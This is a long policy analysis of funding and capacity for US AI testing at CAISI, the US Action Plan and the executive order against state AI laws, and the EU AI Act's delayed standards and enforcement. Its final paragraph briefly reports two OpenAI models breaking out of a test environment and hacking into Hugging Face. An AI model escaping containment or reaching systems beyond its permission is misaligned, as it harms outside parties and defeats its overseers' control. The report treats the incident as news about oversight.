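| $15 million | That $10 million plus half of the $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
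| $11 million | The starting level in the president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $27 million | The $11 million plus a requested increase of $16 million |
| $28 million | The $11 million plus an increase of $17 million, the figure in NIST's March 2026 budget presentation |

The $1 million differences may just reflect rounding and small adjustments to the starting level. The loan matters more. According to IFP's schedule, the money ran out at the end of September 2026. Unless Congress approves an increase, the centre will have about a third less to spend in fiscal 2027 than in 2026, and it may have to repay the loan.

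The requested increase would more than double the centre's appropriation. The money would come out of other research, because both the president's request and the House bill would shrink NIST's laboratory budget.

Few people in Washington defend the centre's current budget. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A bill then before the House to write the centre into law set its funding at $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said the real need was closer to $100 million. But he had withdrawn an amendment for that amount because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

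### What $84 million would pay for

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what the centre's tasks would cost. It interviewed people at leading AI evaluation organisations, compared staffing at similar institutes and arrived at $84 million a year for all the tasks related to AI readiness. IFP campaigns for a larger centre and signed ARI (2026), an April letter that urged Congress to raise NIST's AI funding. The estimate is useful mainly because IFP states its assumptions, so readers can check them.

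IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. This gives about $350,000 per post. It then estimates the staff for four areas of work at a total cost of $52 million, which would be about 149 people at $350,000 each.

Support staff come next, at one for every six to ten technical staff. IFP adds 10 percent of the salary bill for overheads. Contracts and grants cost another 10 percent of the resulting sum, and computing costs 8 percent of it. Applying these ratios gives the following budget:

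| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 |
| **Subtotal for the four areas** | **52.0** |
| Support staff | 5.2–8.7 |
| Overheads | 5.7–6.1 |
| Contracts and grants | 6.3–6.7 |
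| Computing | 5.0–5.3 |
| **Total from these ratios** | **about 74–79** |
| **IFP's published total** | **up to 84** |

The ratios leave a gap of $5 million to $10 million. Leadership posts may account for some of it, since IFP counts leaders separately from the technical teams. Either total is at least five times the centre's 2026 funding, so the gap is too small to change the argument.

On the same assumptions, $10 million would pay for only about 28 posts if the centre spent it all on staff, or about 22 if it divided the money between staff, overheads, contracts and computing as IFP suggests.

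| Annual budget | Posts if all the money goes on staff | Posts with IFP's other costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | 43 | 33 |
| $27 million | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | 240 | 185 |

These are estimates of what the money would buy, not counts of the centre's employees. Staff on loan from other agencies would add to them. On IFP's ratios, a $10 million centre would also have less than $700,000 a year for computing, which is very little for an organisation that has to run large models repeatedly to test what they can do.

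Some of IFP's assumptions probably make the total too high. IFP takes its 1.8 multiplier from NIST as a whole, whose laboratories need costly instruments and special buildings, and then adds overheads. It also charges the full technical rate for administrative staff. Other assumptions make the total too low. Senior AI researchers can earn far more than $195,200 elsewhere, and IFP accepts that the centre would need special pay authority to hire them. IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major changes, which seems optimistic given how fast models are improving.

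IFP's cheaper version of the centre would cost $26 million and cover basic evaluations of the most serious risks, baseline standards and a small team for international work. The existing centre has already done some of this on $10 million to $15 million. IFP doubted that even a $26 million centre could get AI-specific incident response into industry standards, but in October 2026 the existing centre published incident practices with the NSA and CISA. Those practices are voluntary and not yet an industry standard, and the two partner agencies are much larger. Still, this suggests that $26 million is what it costs to do these tasks regularly and well, and that a smaller centre can do parts of them.

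More money would not remove every limit. Kratsios told the hearing that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models, because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He proposed bringing them in for fixed "tours of duty". That may attract good people, but the government would have to replace them every few years.

### How Britain's institute compares

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money and staff than CAISI, its American counterpart, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million appropriation and Transformer included the loan. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90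 million, which is close to IFP's estimate for a fully equipped American centre.

Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. Its budget is nearly six times as large, so it can spend up to twice as much per person, leaving more for salaries, computing or outside research.

IFP calculates that matching Britain's spending on AI testing as a share of the government budget would cost the United States $850 million a year. That figure is a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same in any country, so a larger government does not need a proportionally larger testing centre.

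OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, but the difference is consistent with the gap in resources between the two.

Besides its larger budget, the British institute seems to have more influence inside government, although it also lacks regulatory powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. The American centre has strong researchers too, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, but in the United States the people who understood the models were further from those who made the decisions.

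### Did a small centre leave the government unprepared?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first limited its use to selected organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. IFP argues that the government was largely unprepared for these models and that a better-funded centre would have helped. It cites a hastily formed task force, an impromptu meeting between financial officials and bank chiefs, and CISA's lack of access to Mythos even weeks after its release.

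These events show poor preparation, but they are weak evidence that the centre's size caused it. By IFP's own account, people had been warning for more than a year that models were approaching this level. A larger centre could have made those warnings more precise and taken them to more officials, but it could not have made the White House act on them. Until that spring, the administration had put rapid innovation ahead of safety measures. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the testing agreements of early May a sharp change from that approach.

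CISA's lack of access also had little to do with the centre's payroll. Anthropic was limiting who could use its Mythos model, and the government had no settled way to decide which agencies needed it first. The centre was well placed to help because it had worked with Anthropic since 2024. But the White House removed the centre's new director, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, the same month the company announced Mythos.

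Officials then looked elsewhere for a testing body. At the start of May they were considering having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The idea came up in the office of the National Cyber Director. Around the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited the director to help run CAISI.

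Staffing may have mattered more at CISA, the agency that has to help hospitals, utilities and other operators defend themselves. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Losing those staff affects readiness for cyberattacks more directly than the size of a testing centre does. Even so, the June order made CISA one of the three agencies in charge of the new classified tests.

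## How much of the 2025 and 2026 US directives has been carried out?

By late August 2026, US agencies had done some public work on most of the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations but had completed only seven. They did worse on President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Agencies missed all three of the deadlines that fell on 11 March 2026, and in late November the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still had only a draft of the policy statement the order required.

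### The Action Plan after 13 months

The figures for the plan come from *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The center sorted the plan's recommendations by what it could verify publicly on 27 August 2026.

| Class | Recommendations | Example | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 (7%) | GSA's tools and agreements for buying commercial AI | Evidence that agencies now buy AI better |
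| Partly implemented | 54 (52%) | Wider access to computing power, through the NSF's shared research resource | The market in computing power that the plan also proposed |
| In progress | 9 (9%) | The AI exports programme, which had received 78 applications | A public choice of which export packages to support |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 (32%) | A way for companies that make DNA to order to share information about suspicious customers | Any public sign of one |

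The Wilson Center does not say which class each of its examples belongs to, so the table lists the examples that best fit its description of each class.

The Wilson Center concludes that most of the recommendations have made progress even by a strict standard. That is true if "partly implemented" counts as progress, which gives 61 of 103, or 59 percent. But the Wilson Center does not explain how much work a recommendation needed to count as partly implemented, or how that class differs from "in progress". It could include both a recommendation for which an agency had published a first draft and one for which an agency was running a large programme.

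The Wilson Center also had no category for recommendations that agencies have not carried out, even though it says that the government has not created a market in computing power. Its 33 unverifiable recommendations may therefore include some that agencies worked on in secret or without publishing the results, and others that they did not work on at all. The Stanford researchers who checked the 2019 and 2020 directives counted failures separately from unknowns, so their 27 percent is not comparable with the 7 percent here.

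Some of the evidence of progress consists of new directives that agencies still have to carry out. On national security, the Wilson Center relies partly on two presidential memoranda, one of which told agencies to speed up their access to advanced models and draw up a roadmap for high-security computing. Other evidence predates the plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The Energy Department had already identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres by April of that year.

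Even the number of recommendations is uncertain. NIST and *One Year Later*, an article in the government technology magazine GovCIO, both put it at more than 90, so the Wilson Center probably split some of them into several. The tracker by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists who is responsible for each provision but not whether they have finished, so it cannot be used to check the audit.

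### Which recommendations went furthest?

The Wilson Center found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing an "administrative artifact", such as guidance, a call for comments or a funding announcement. It found less progress where the work depended on construction, appropriations, long cooperation between agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

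Infrastructure is the clearest example. Two data centre projects, in Richmond and Ohio, have entered FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits. The Energy Department has chosen four of its sites for a first round, and a company is negotiating a lease at one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres. The Wilson Center found no completed data centre, added power or shorter permitting time that it could attribute to the plan.

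This pattern is real, but it is weak evidence about the effect of funding. Nobody could plan, approve and build a major power line in 13 months, however well funded. Even with about $1.9 billion to offer for transmission upgrades, the Energy Department had only got as far as inviting applications. Like most public counts, the audit is also biased towards documents.

The exports programme appears to be waiting on application reviews rather than money. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, have said how they could finance AI exports, but they had no selected packages to finance because the Commerce Department and other agencies were still reviewing applications. Diplomats got 35 countries to sign a statement on AI at a June 2026 summit.

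Some agencies delivered working services. The NSF's research computing resource, which had served about 150 teams by October 2024, has now supported more than 600, using contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. GovCIO reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026, six months after its launch. GSA offers other agencies a similar platform for free. CAISI's reports on Chinese models also came out of ongoing work. In each case the agency could buy, borrow or reuse something that already existed, which seems to have mattered more than whether it was producing a document or a service.

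Agencies also neglected some follow-up that would have needed little money or staff. According to the Wilson Center, GAO found that GSA and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. A few people could record these lessons, and without that record GSA will struggle to show that its new purchasing tools help.

### What happened to the order against state AI laws?

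Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order gave federal agencies ways to pressure states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The agencies could sue those states, withhold broadband money from them, or argue that federal rules override their laws.

On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department completed the easiest of the first tasks by setting up a task force of lawyers to challenge state laws. No other agency met its deadline, according to WLF (2026), a 22 June commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* had listed the same three items as missing in late April.

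| Task | Agency | Due | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI, and when it overrides state laws | FTC | 11 March 2026 | Draft issued 1 July; still a draft on 29 November |
| Evaluation of state AI laws that names the onerous ones | Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 22 June |
| Notice making states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | Commerce | 11 March 2026 | States still waiting for the spending guidance on 30 September |
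| Start of a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Within 90 days of the Commerce evaluation | Waiting for the evaluation in June |

On 20 March, the White House also published the proposal for Congress that the order called for. It is a four-page framework, which Axios described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

The FTC told Axios in April that its statement would come out "very soon". The agency released it ten weeks later as a proposal, after a 2–0 vote by the commissioners, and accepted public comments until 31 July. Four months after that deadline, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed.

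The broadband notice became part of a larger delay. A $42.45 billion federal programme to extend internet access will have about $21 billion left after planned construction. States had expected to spend some of that on activities such as training and helping people get online. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, withdrew its approval for such spending in June 2025, six months before Trump's order. States with no AI law have therefore had to wait too.

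NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026 that new guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency said it would direct some of the money to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had left out. It added that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). StateScoop found that the September notice left open how states could spend money on anything other than construction. At the end of the month, six senators from both parties and an independent wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to demand an answer (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

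The Justice Department had more effect. In March the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) noted that the task force had filed no lawsuits, partly because under the order Commerce was to identify the laws first. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case without waiting for Commerce's list. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law to replace the act, before any court had decided whether the original was valid.

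WLF cautions that the department relied on a private company to bring that case and would find it harder to win its own. Despite the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

### Legal difficulty or too few staff?

Legal difficulty explains the FTC's delay better than a staff shortage does. The commission had to extend its power over deceptive business practices to a new purpose. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output* (2026) notes that the commission's earlier AI work mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. Under the proposal, an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it steers its model's answers towards ideological goals without telling them. A state law that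 forces companies to do this would then conflict with federal law, which would prevail.

Each step is open to challenge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to override state law. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, argues that the proposal ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech and identifies no consumer whom a company deceived. Both oppose the policy, but Axios also judged that agencies had hard assignments and little time to write new policies that would survive in court.

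Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for the state's AI Act while the FTC was drafting. Seven weeks later, the FTC (2026) announcement still used the original act as its example of a state law that federal law might override.

Legal difficulty explains less about the Commerce Department's evaluation. A few lawyers could probably have surveyed the state laws in 90 days. Publishing the result is riskier, because it would name the states that might lose money, identify targets for lawsuits and trigger the FCC's deadline. Officials have both legal and political reasons to delay, because the department would have to defend its choices in court and to legislators from the states it named.

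NTIA said it missed the March date because it needed more time to decide which uses to allow and which states might be ineligible, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Those are questions of law and policy. The order applied the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by federal law", which left NTIA to work out how far that was. By the summer it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the penalty, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. Roth also preferred to spend the money on upgrading emergency call centres.

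Staffing may still have contributed to the missed deadlines. NTIA was approving 56 state and territorial broadband plans during the same months and did not finish until about the start of September. Officials are unlikely to tell reporters that they lack the staff for one of the president's priorities, and Commerce and the FCC did not answer Axios. But no agency has publicly blamed a missed deadline under this order on staff or money, and nobody has shown that extra staff would have produced the documents on time.

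The administration may also have lost interest in working through agencies. WLF thinks the administration shifted its effort to Congress with the March framework, since only Congress has broad power to override state laws. Overriding state laws through Congress has become harder too. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors of the leading bill are rewriting it to protect state laws that are stronger than the federal one.

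### Did agencies follow the 2025 rules for their own AI?

Agencies did much of the paperwork required by OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, but the available evidence on safeguards is poor. The memo, which replaced M-24-10, required OMB to supply templates and convene a council of Chief AI Officers by early July 2025. Agencies had to produce a compliance plan and a policy on generative AI, in addition to the strategies due that September and the yearly inventories.

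As in 2024, agencies used their compliance plans to list obstacles. FedScoop's *AI Compliance Plans* found that agencies cited many of the same barriers to using AI but differed widely in how they handled high-impact uses. Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, so similar systems may get different safeguards if two agencies apply the definition differently.

Some of the strategies make promises that agencies will need staff to carry out. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans an "AI Corps" of experts to lead its work on products, data and standards, according to GovCIO. The department could publish its strategy on time and still be recruiting for the corps years later.

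The safeguards were harder to carry out than the inventories. M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to apply minimum practices, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, to high-impact uses. In the 2025 inventories, most entries for high-impact systems already in operation still had incomplete information on risk management.

Those entries describe where agencies stood before the deadline, so they do not prove that agencies missed it. An agency might also have tested a system but not filled in the form. Still, many agencies had a great deal left to do or document in the final months, and this part of the memo had the most direct effect on the public.

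### How many AI duties do agencies have at once?

New directives add to older ones that still apply. GAO found 94 requirements in force in July 2025, from documents going back to the 2019 order. They include 15 for OMB and nine for OSTP.

Agencies have more to carry out than GAO's count shows. GAO counted only requirements with government-wide reach that still had something to deliver. It left out duties specific to one agency, the Action Plan's recommendations, and every order signed since.

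A count of this kind is a poor measure of the hours of work involved. One of OMB's 15 duties is to update a memo every two years until 2037. Another was to set up AI systems in four pilot projects by December 2025, and each system had to take in data continuously and update its models in near real time. OMB also has to run a yearly AI training programme, brief Congress, and write further guides on buying particular types of AI.

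GAO also listed ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. The ten include OSTP, which dates from 1976, and a few general science bodies with an interest in AI, so the count overstates how many groups are devoted to AI. Still, several rely on the same few officials. OSTP co-chairs two of the committees, houses the National AI Initiative Office and gives the main AI committees administrative support.

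Congress created that office in a 2020 law and said it "shall have sufficient staff", including people on loan from other agencies. This is a clear example of an unfunded directive, because Congress required staff but left other agencies to supply some of them. GSA's AI centre can also use borrowed employees and outside fellows.

GAO listed agencies' AI duties but did not check whether agencies had met them. OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, although OSTP sent written comments. Between August 2024 and July 2025, agencies implemented no more of the recommendations from GAO's 2023 audit, leaving 31 of the 35 open. Agencies were therefore taking on new AI duties with much of the earlier work unfinished.

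### Did money make a difference to the Genesis Mission?

The Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, began without a defined budget and later received a very large pledge. Trump's November 2025 order told the Energy Department to lead it. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of a shared computing platform on at least one of them.

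In July 2026, OSTP director Kratsios told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. The total is 500 times CAISI's annual appropriation, although the government may spend it over several years.

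Kratsios said the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, and at the same hearing legislators asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants the administration was holding up. The pledge therefore looks more like a change of priorities within a shrinking research budget than new money. An administration can find substantial funding this way for a directive it cares about, at the expense of other research.

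It is too early to tell from the mission whether money produces results. Kratsios announced the pledge eight months after the order, when most of the order's deadlines had passed and the 270-day deadline was a month away. GovCIO's July list of the administration's AI achievements describes the mission's aims but gives no scientific results.

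## Did late standards hold up the EU AI Act?

Late standards did hold up the AI Act, but they were only one of several causes. Its main rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A new law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. By then, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that the European Commission had requested in 2023, and it had no legal force yet. The Commission's guidance was also late, and most member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

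### Why the Act depends on standards

The Act covers two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications. The other is AI that acts as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems without specifying how providers should meet them. A system has to be robust, for example, but the Act doesn't specify a test or a passing score. Harmonised standards are meant to supply those details. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement, which is known as a presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the company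 can then point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail.

The standards are voluntary, so the rules could have applied without them. But every company would have had to work out its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would have had little basis for comparing one company's proof with another's. Small firms would probably have struggled most.

### How a standard gets made

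CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write the AI standards, are associations of national standards organisations from 34 countries. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The table shows the progress of the committee's first standard for the Act, EN 18286, which describes how a provider should organise its quality management. The enquiry dates come from Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the vote from the iTeh standards catalogue, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules.

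| Stage | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets a deadline | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text and map each clause to the law; consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies and other interested groups comment | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
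| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the final text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission reviews the standard and cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The steps after drafting took almost a year. NIST finalised its 2024 drafts much faster, but it controls its own documents, and following them doesn't bring the kind of legal protection that following the EU standards does.

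### How late are the standards?

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). In June 2025 it revised its request and moved the deadline to August. That date was already unrealistic, because CEN and CENELEC had said in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

The two bodies took emergency measures that October. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, leaving any remaining comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

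Several members of the drafting committee warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported. The Commission kept up the pressure, stressing at a November meeting in Copenhagen that it urgently needed the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

As of October 2026, the only harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, which supports Article 17, on how a company manages quality. The Commission had not cited any of the standards for Articles 9 to 15, which govern the AI systems themselves. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but these cover all of JTC 21's work, including technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

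The standard on risk management is probably among the closest to completion. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national bodies in May 2026, and the German public enquiry ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 was cited nearly nine months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, the risk management standard would gain legal force in about August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Skipping the vote could save some time, but the full set of standards is very unlikely to be ready by the end of 2026.

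### Who writes the standards and who pays?

More than 1,000 experts from industry, civil society and academia contribute to the AI standards through five working groups and the national bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Most work for an employer that covers their time, so they usually fit the drafting around another job.

Public funding is small by comparison. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it at over €7 million for more than 900 people, covering all information technology standards, not just AI. That is roughly €8,000 each, enough for travel and a few weeks' work.

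The standards bodies also rely on selling standards for part of their income. DIN, the German body, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that charging for documents that in effect become part of EU law has led to court cases. It also describes a concern that the standards will serve large companies better than citizens and small firms. The funding gives some reason for this concern, since charities and start-ups often cannot pay someone to attend meetings for years, as a large company can.

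### Why did drafting take so long?

Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, lists several causes: the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable, the need for consensus, and legal requirements that existing international standards do not cover.

With 1,000 contributors, a shortage of people with time to draft is a more plausible cause than a shortage of people overall. It would explain why CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed texts to a small group of active experts. But in October 2025 the two bodies reduced the number of drafters and steps and announced no extra money or staff, which suggests they saw the process itself as a large part of the problem.

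The evidence that difficulty reaching consensus caused delays is more direct. In a 2024 brief, the Commission's Joint Research Centre said that committees had often found it hard to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. It said these disputes had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" and caused delays. The committee was therefore losing time before it had much text to discuss. Extra money might have helped by paying for more meetings, but it would not have settled the disagreements.

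The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act, and revised it only after the first deadline had passed. JTC 21 therefore began work without knowing exactly what the law would require. That uncertainty explains some of the early delay but little of the later delay, because the committee could read the final Act from July 2024.

AI is also difficult to standardise. A standard normally describes a test that independent laboratories can repeat with the same result, but a model can give different answers to the same input. Its behaviour may also change with every update, and it depends on data the provider may not control. Bisconti and Galisai add that a general AI standard cannot set one acceptable error rate, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for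 methods and separate standards that set thresholds for each sector.

Borrowing from international standards would have saved some of this work. A committee of ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations, has been writing AI standards since 2018. But JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024). International standards are not written to meet the Act's requirements, so adopting them unchanged could have left gaps.

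The first standard to arrive covered quality management, one of the most familiar subjects on the list. That fits the view that novelty slowed the others. On this evidence, disagreement and technical difficulty explain more of the delay than a lack of money does, although nobody has published figures on how many hours the experts worked.

### How lawmakers changed the dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Under the proposal, the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules would depend on the availability of standards and other support (ETUC, 2025). For uses such as CV screening, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest.

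The European Parliament and the EU's member governments chose fixed dates instead. They completed the law in July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
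| Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules will then apply even if the standards are late again. Lawmakers could postpone the rules a second time, and a company that expects this has less reason to prepare.

In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, attributed the delay to late standards, but also to late guidance, the lack of "common specifications", and the slow creation of national authorities. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. The Commission told Euronews in April 2025 that it might consider temporary alternatives. It also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to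 Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Officials said they needed more time to deal with the comments they had received.

Some products will escape the rules for much longer than the 16-month delay. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. The delay gives companies more time to put exempt systems on the market. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

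### Did industry want the delay anyway?

Companies had reasons to want a delay whether or not the standards were ready. The delay postponed compliance costs and widened the exemption for existing products. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. The Commission presented its proposal as a way to free businesses to innovate and grow.

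The Omnibus also made changes that late standards cannot explain. Lawmakers weakened companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, cut the information some providers have to register, and moved most AI in machinery from the Act to separate machinery rules. They were trying to reduce the burden on business as well as solve a timing problem.

It is much harder to show that companies made the standards late. Their employees sit on the drafting committee, so they had an opportunity as well as a motive, but there is no public evidence that they dragged out the work. The first missed deadline also came seven months before the Commission proposed the delay. Companies on the committee can hardly be responsible for the Commission's late guidelines or for governments that had not named an authority.

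Much of the drafting takes place in private, which makes outside checks difficult. An organisation questioned the Commission about the transparency of the process and the range of experts on JTC 21, then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

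*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) instead argues that the delay mostly helped the EU institutions, giving them more time without fixing the law. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus's changes largely cosmetic. The preamble gives her some support, since most of the late items it lists were the responsibility of the Commission or national governments.

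### Did member states name their authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose authorities to enforce the Act and tell the Commission which one would be the single point of contact. By March 2026, more than half a year after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It is unclear how many have done so since, but in July lawmakers were still citing missing authorities as a reason for the delay.

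This is a surprisingly poor result for a task that mostly involves naming a public body. US agencies appointed AI officials quickly, but they could add the title to an existing job. An EU government often has to choose between several regulators and pass a law to give one of them new powers. Funding may have contributed to the delays, since the chosen body will need staff who understand AI, but the count does not show why each country was late.

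The figure also counts notifications rather than working regulators. A country may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, or named one with hardly any staff.

### Can the AI Office enforce the Act?

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that uses these powers had 36 staff on that date, not counting the AI Office's other units.

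The Omnibus gave the office more to do. The office will now supervise many AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, as well as AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can also run a scheme for testing new AI systems under supervision. When a national authority asks it to act on a system it supervises, it must say within four months whether it will.

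Lawmakers did not attach money to these tasks. They wrote in the preamble that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the office, including enough permanent experts, but without overriding the EU's normal budget process. The wording resembles the clause in US executive orders that makes work subject to available appropriations. The office can cite the preamble when it asks for more staff, but the preamble does not create any posts.

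The office has nonetheless started to use its powers. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A small team can write such letters, but checking the answers and testing the models independently will take far more work, particularly if several companies need attention at once.

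An incident in July had already shown how much the office relies on companies for information. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post and urged the office to be more active. More staff could help the office follow up on such cases, but at the time it also lacked the power to enforce the rules on model providers.

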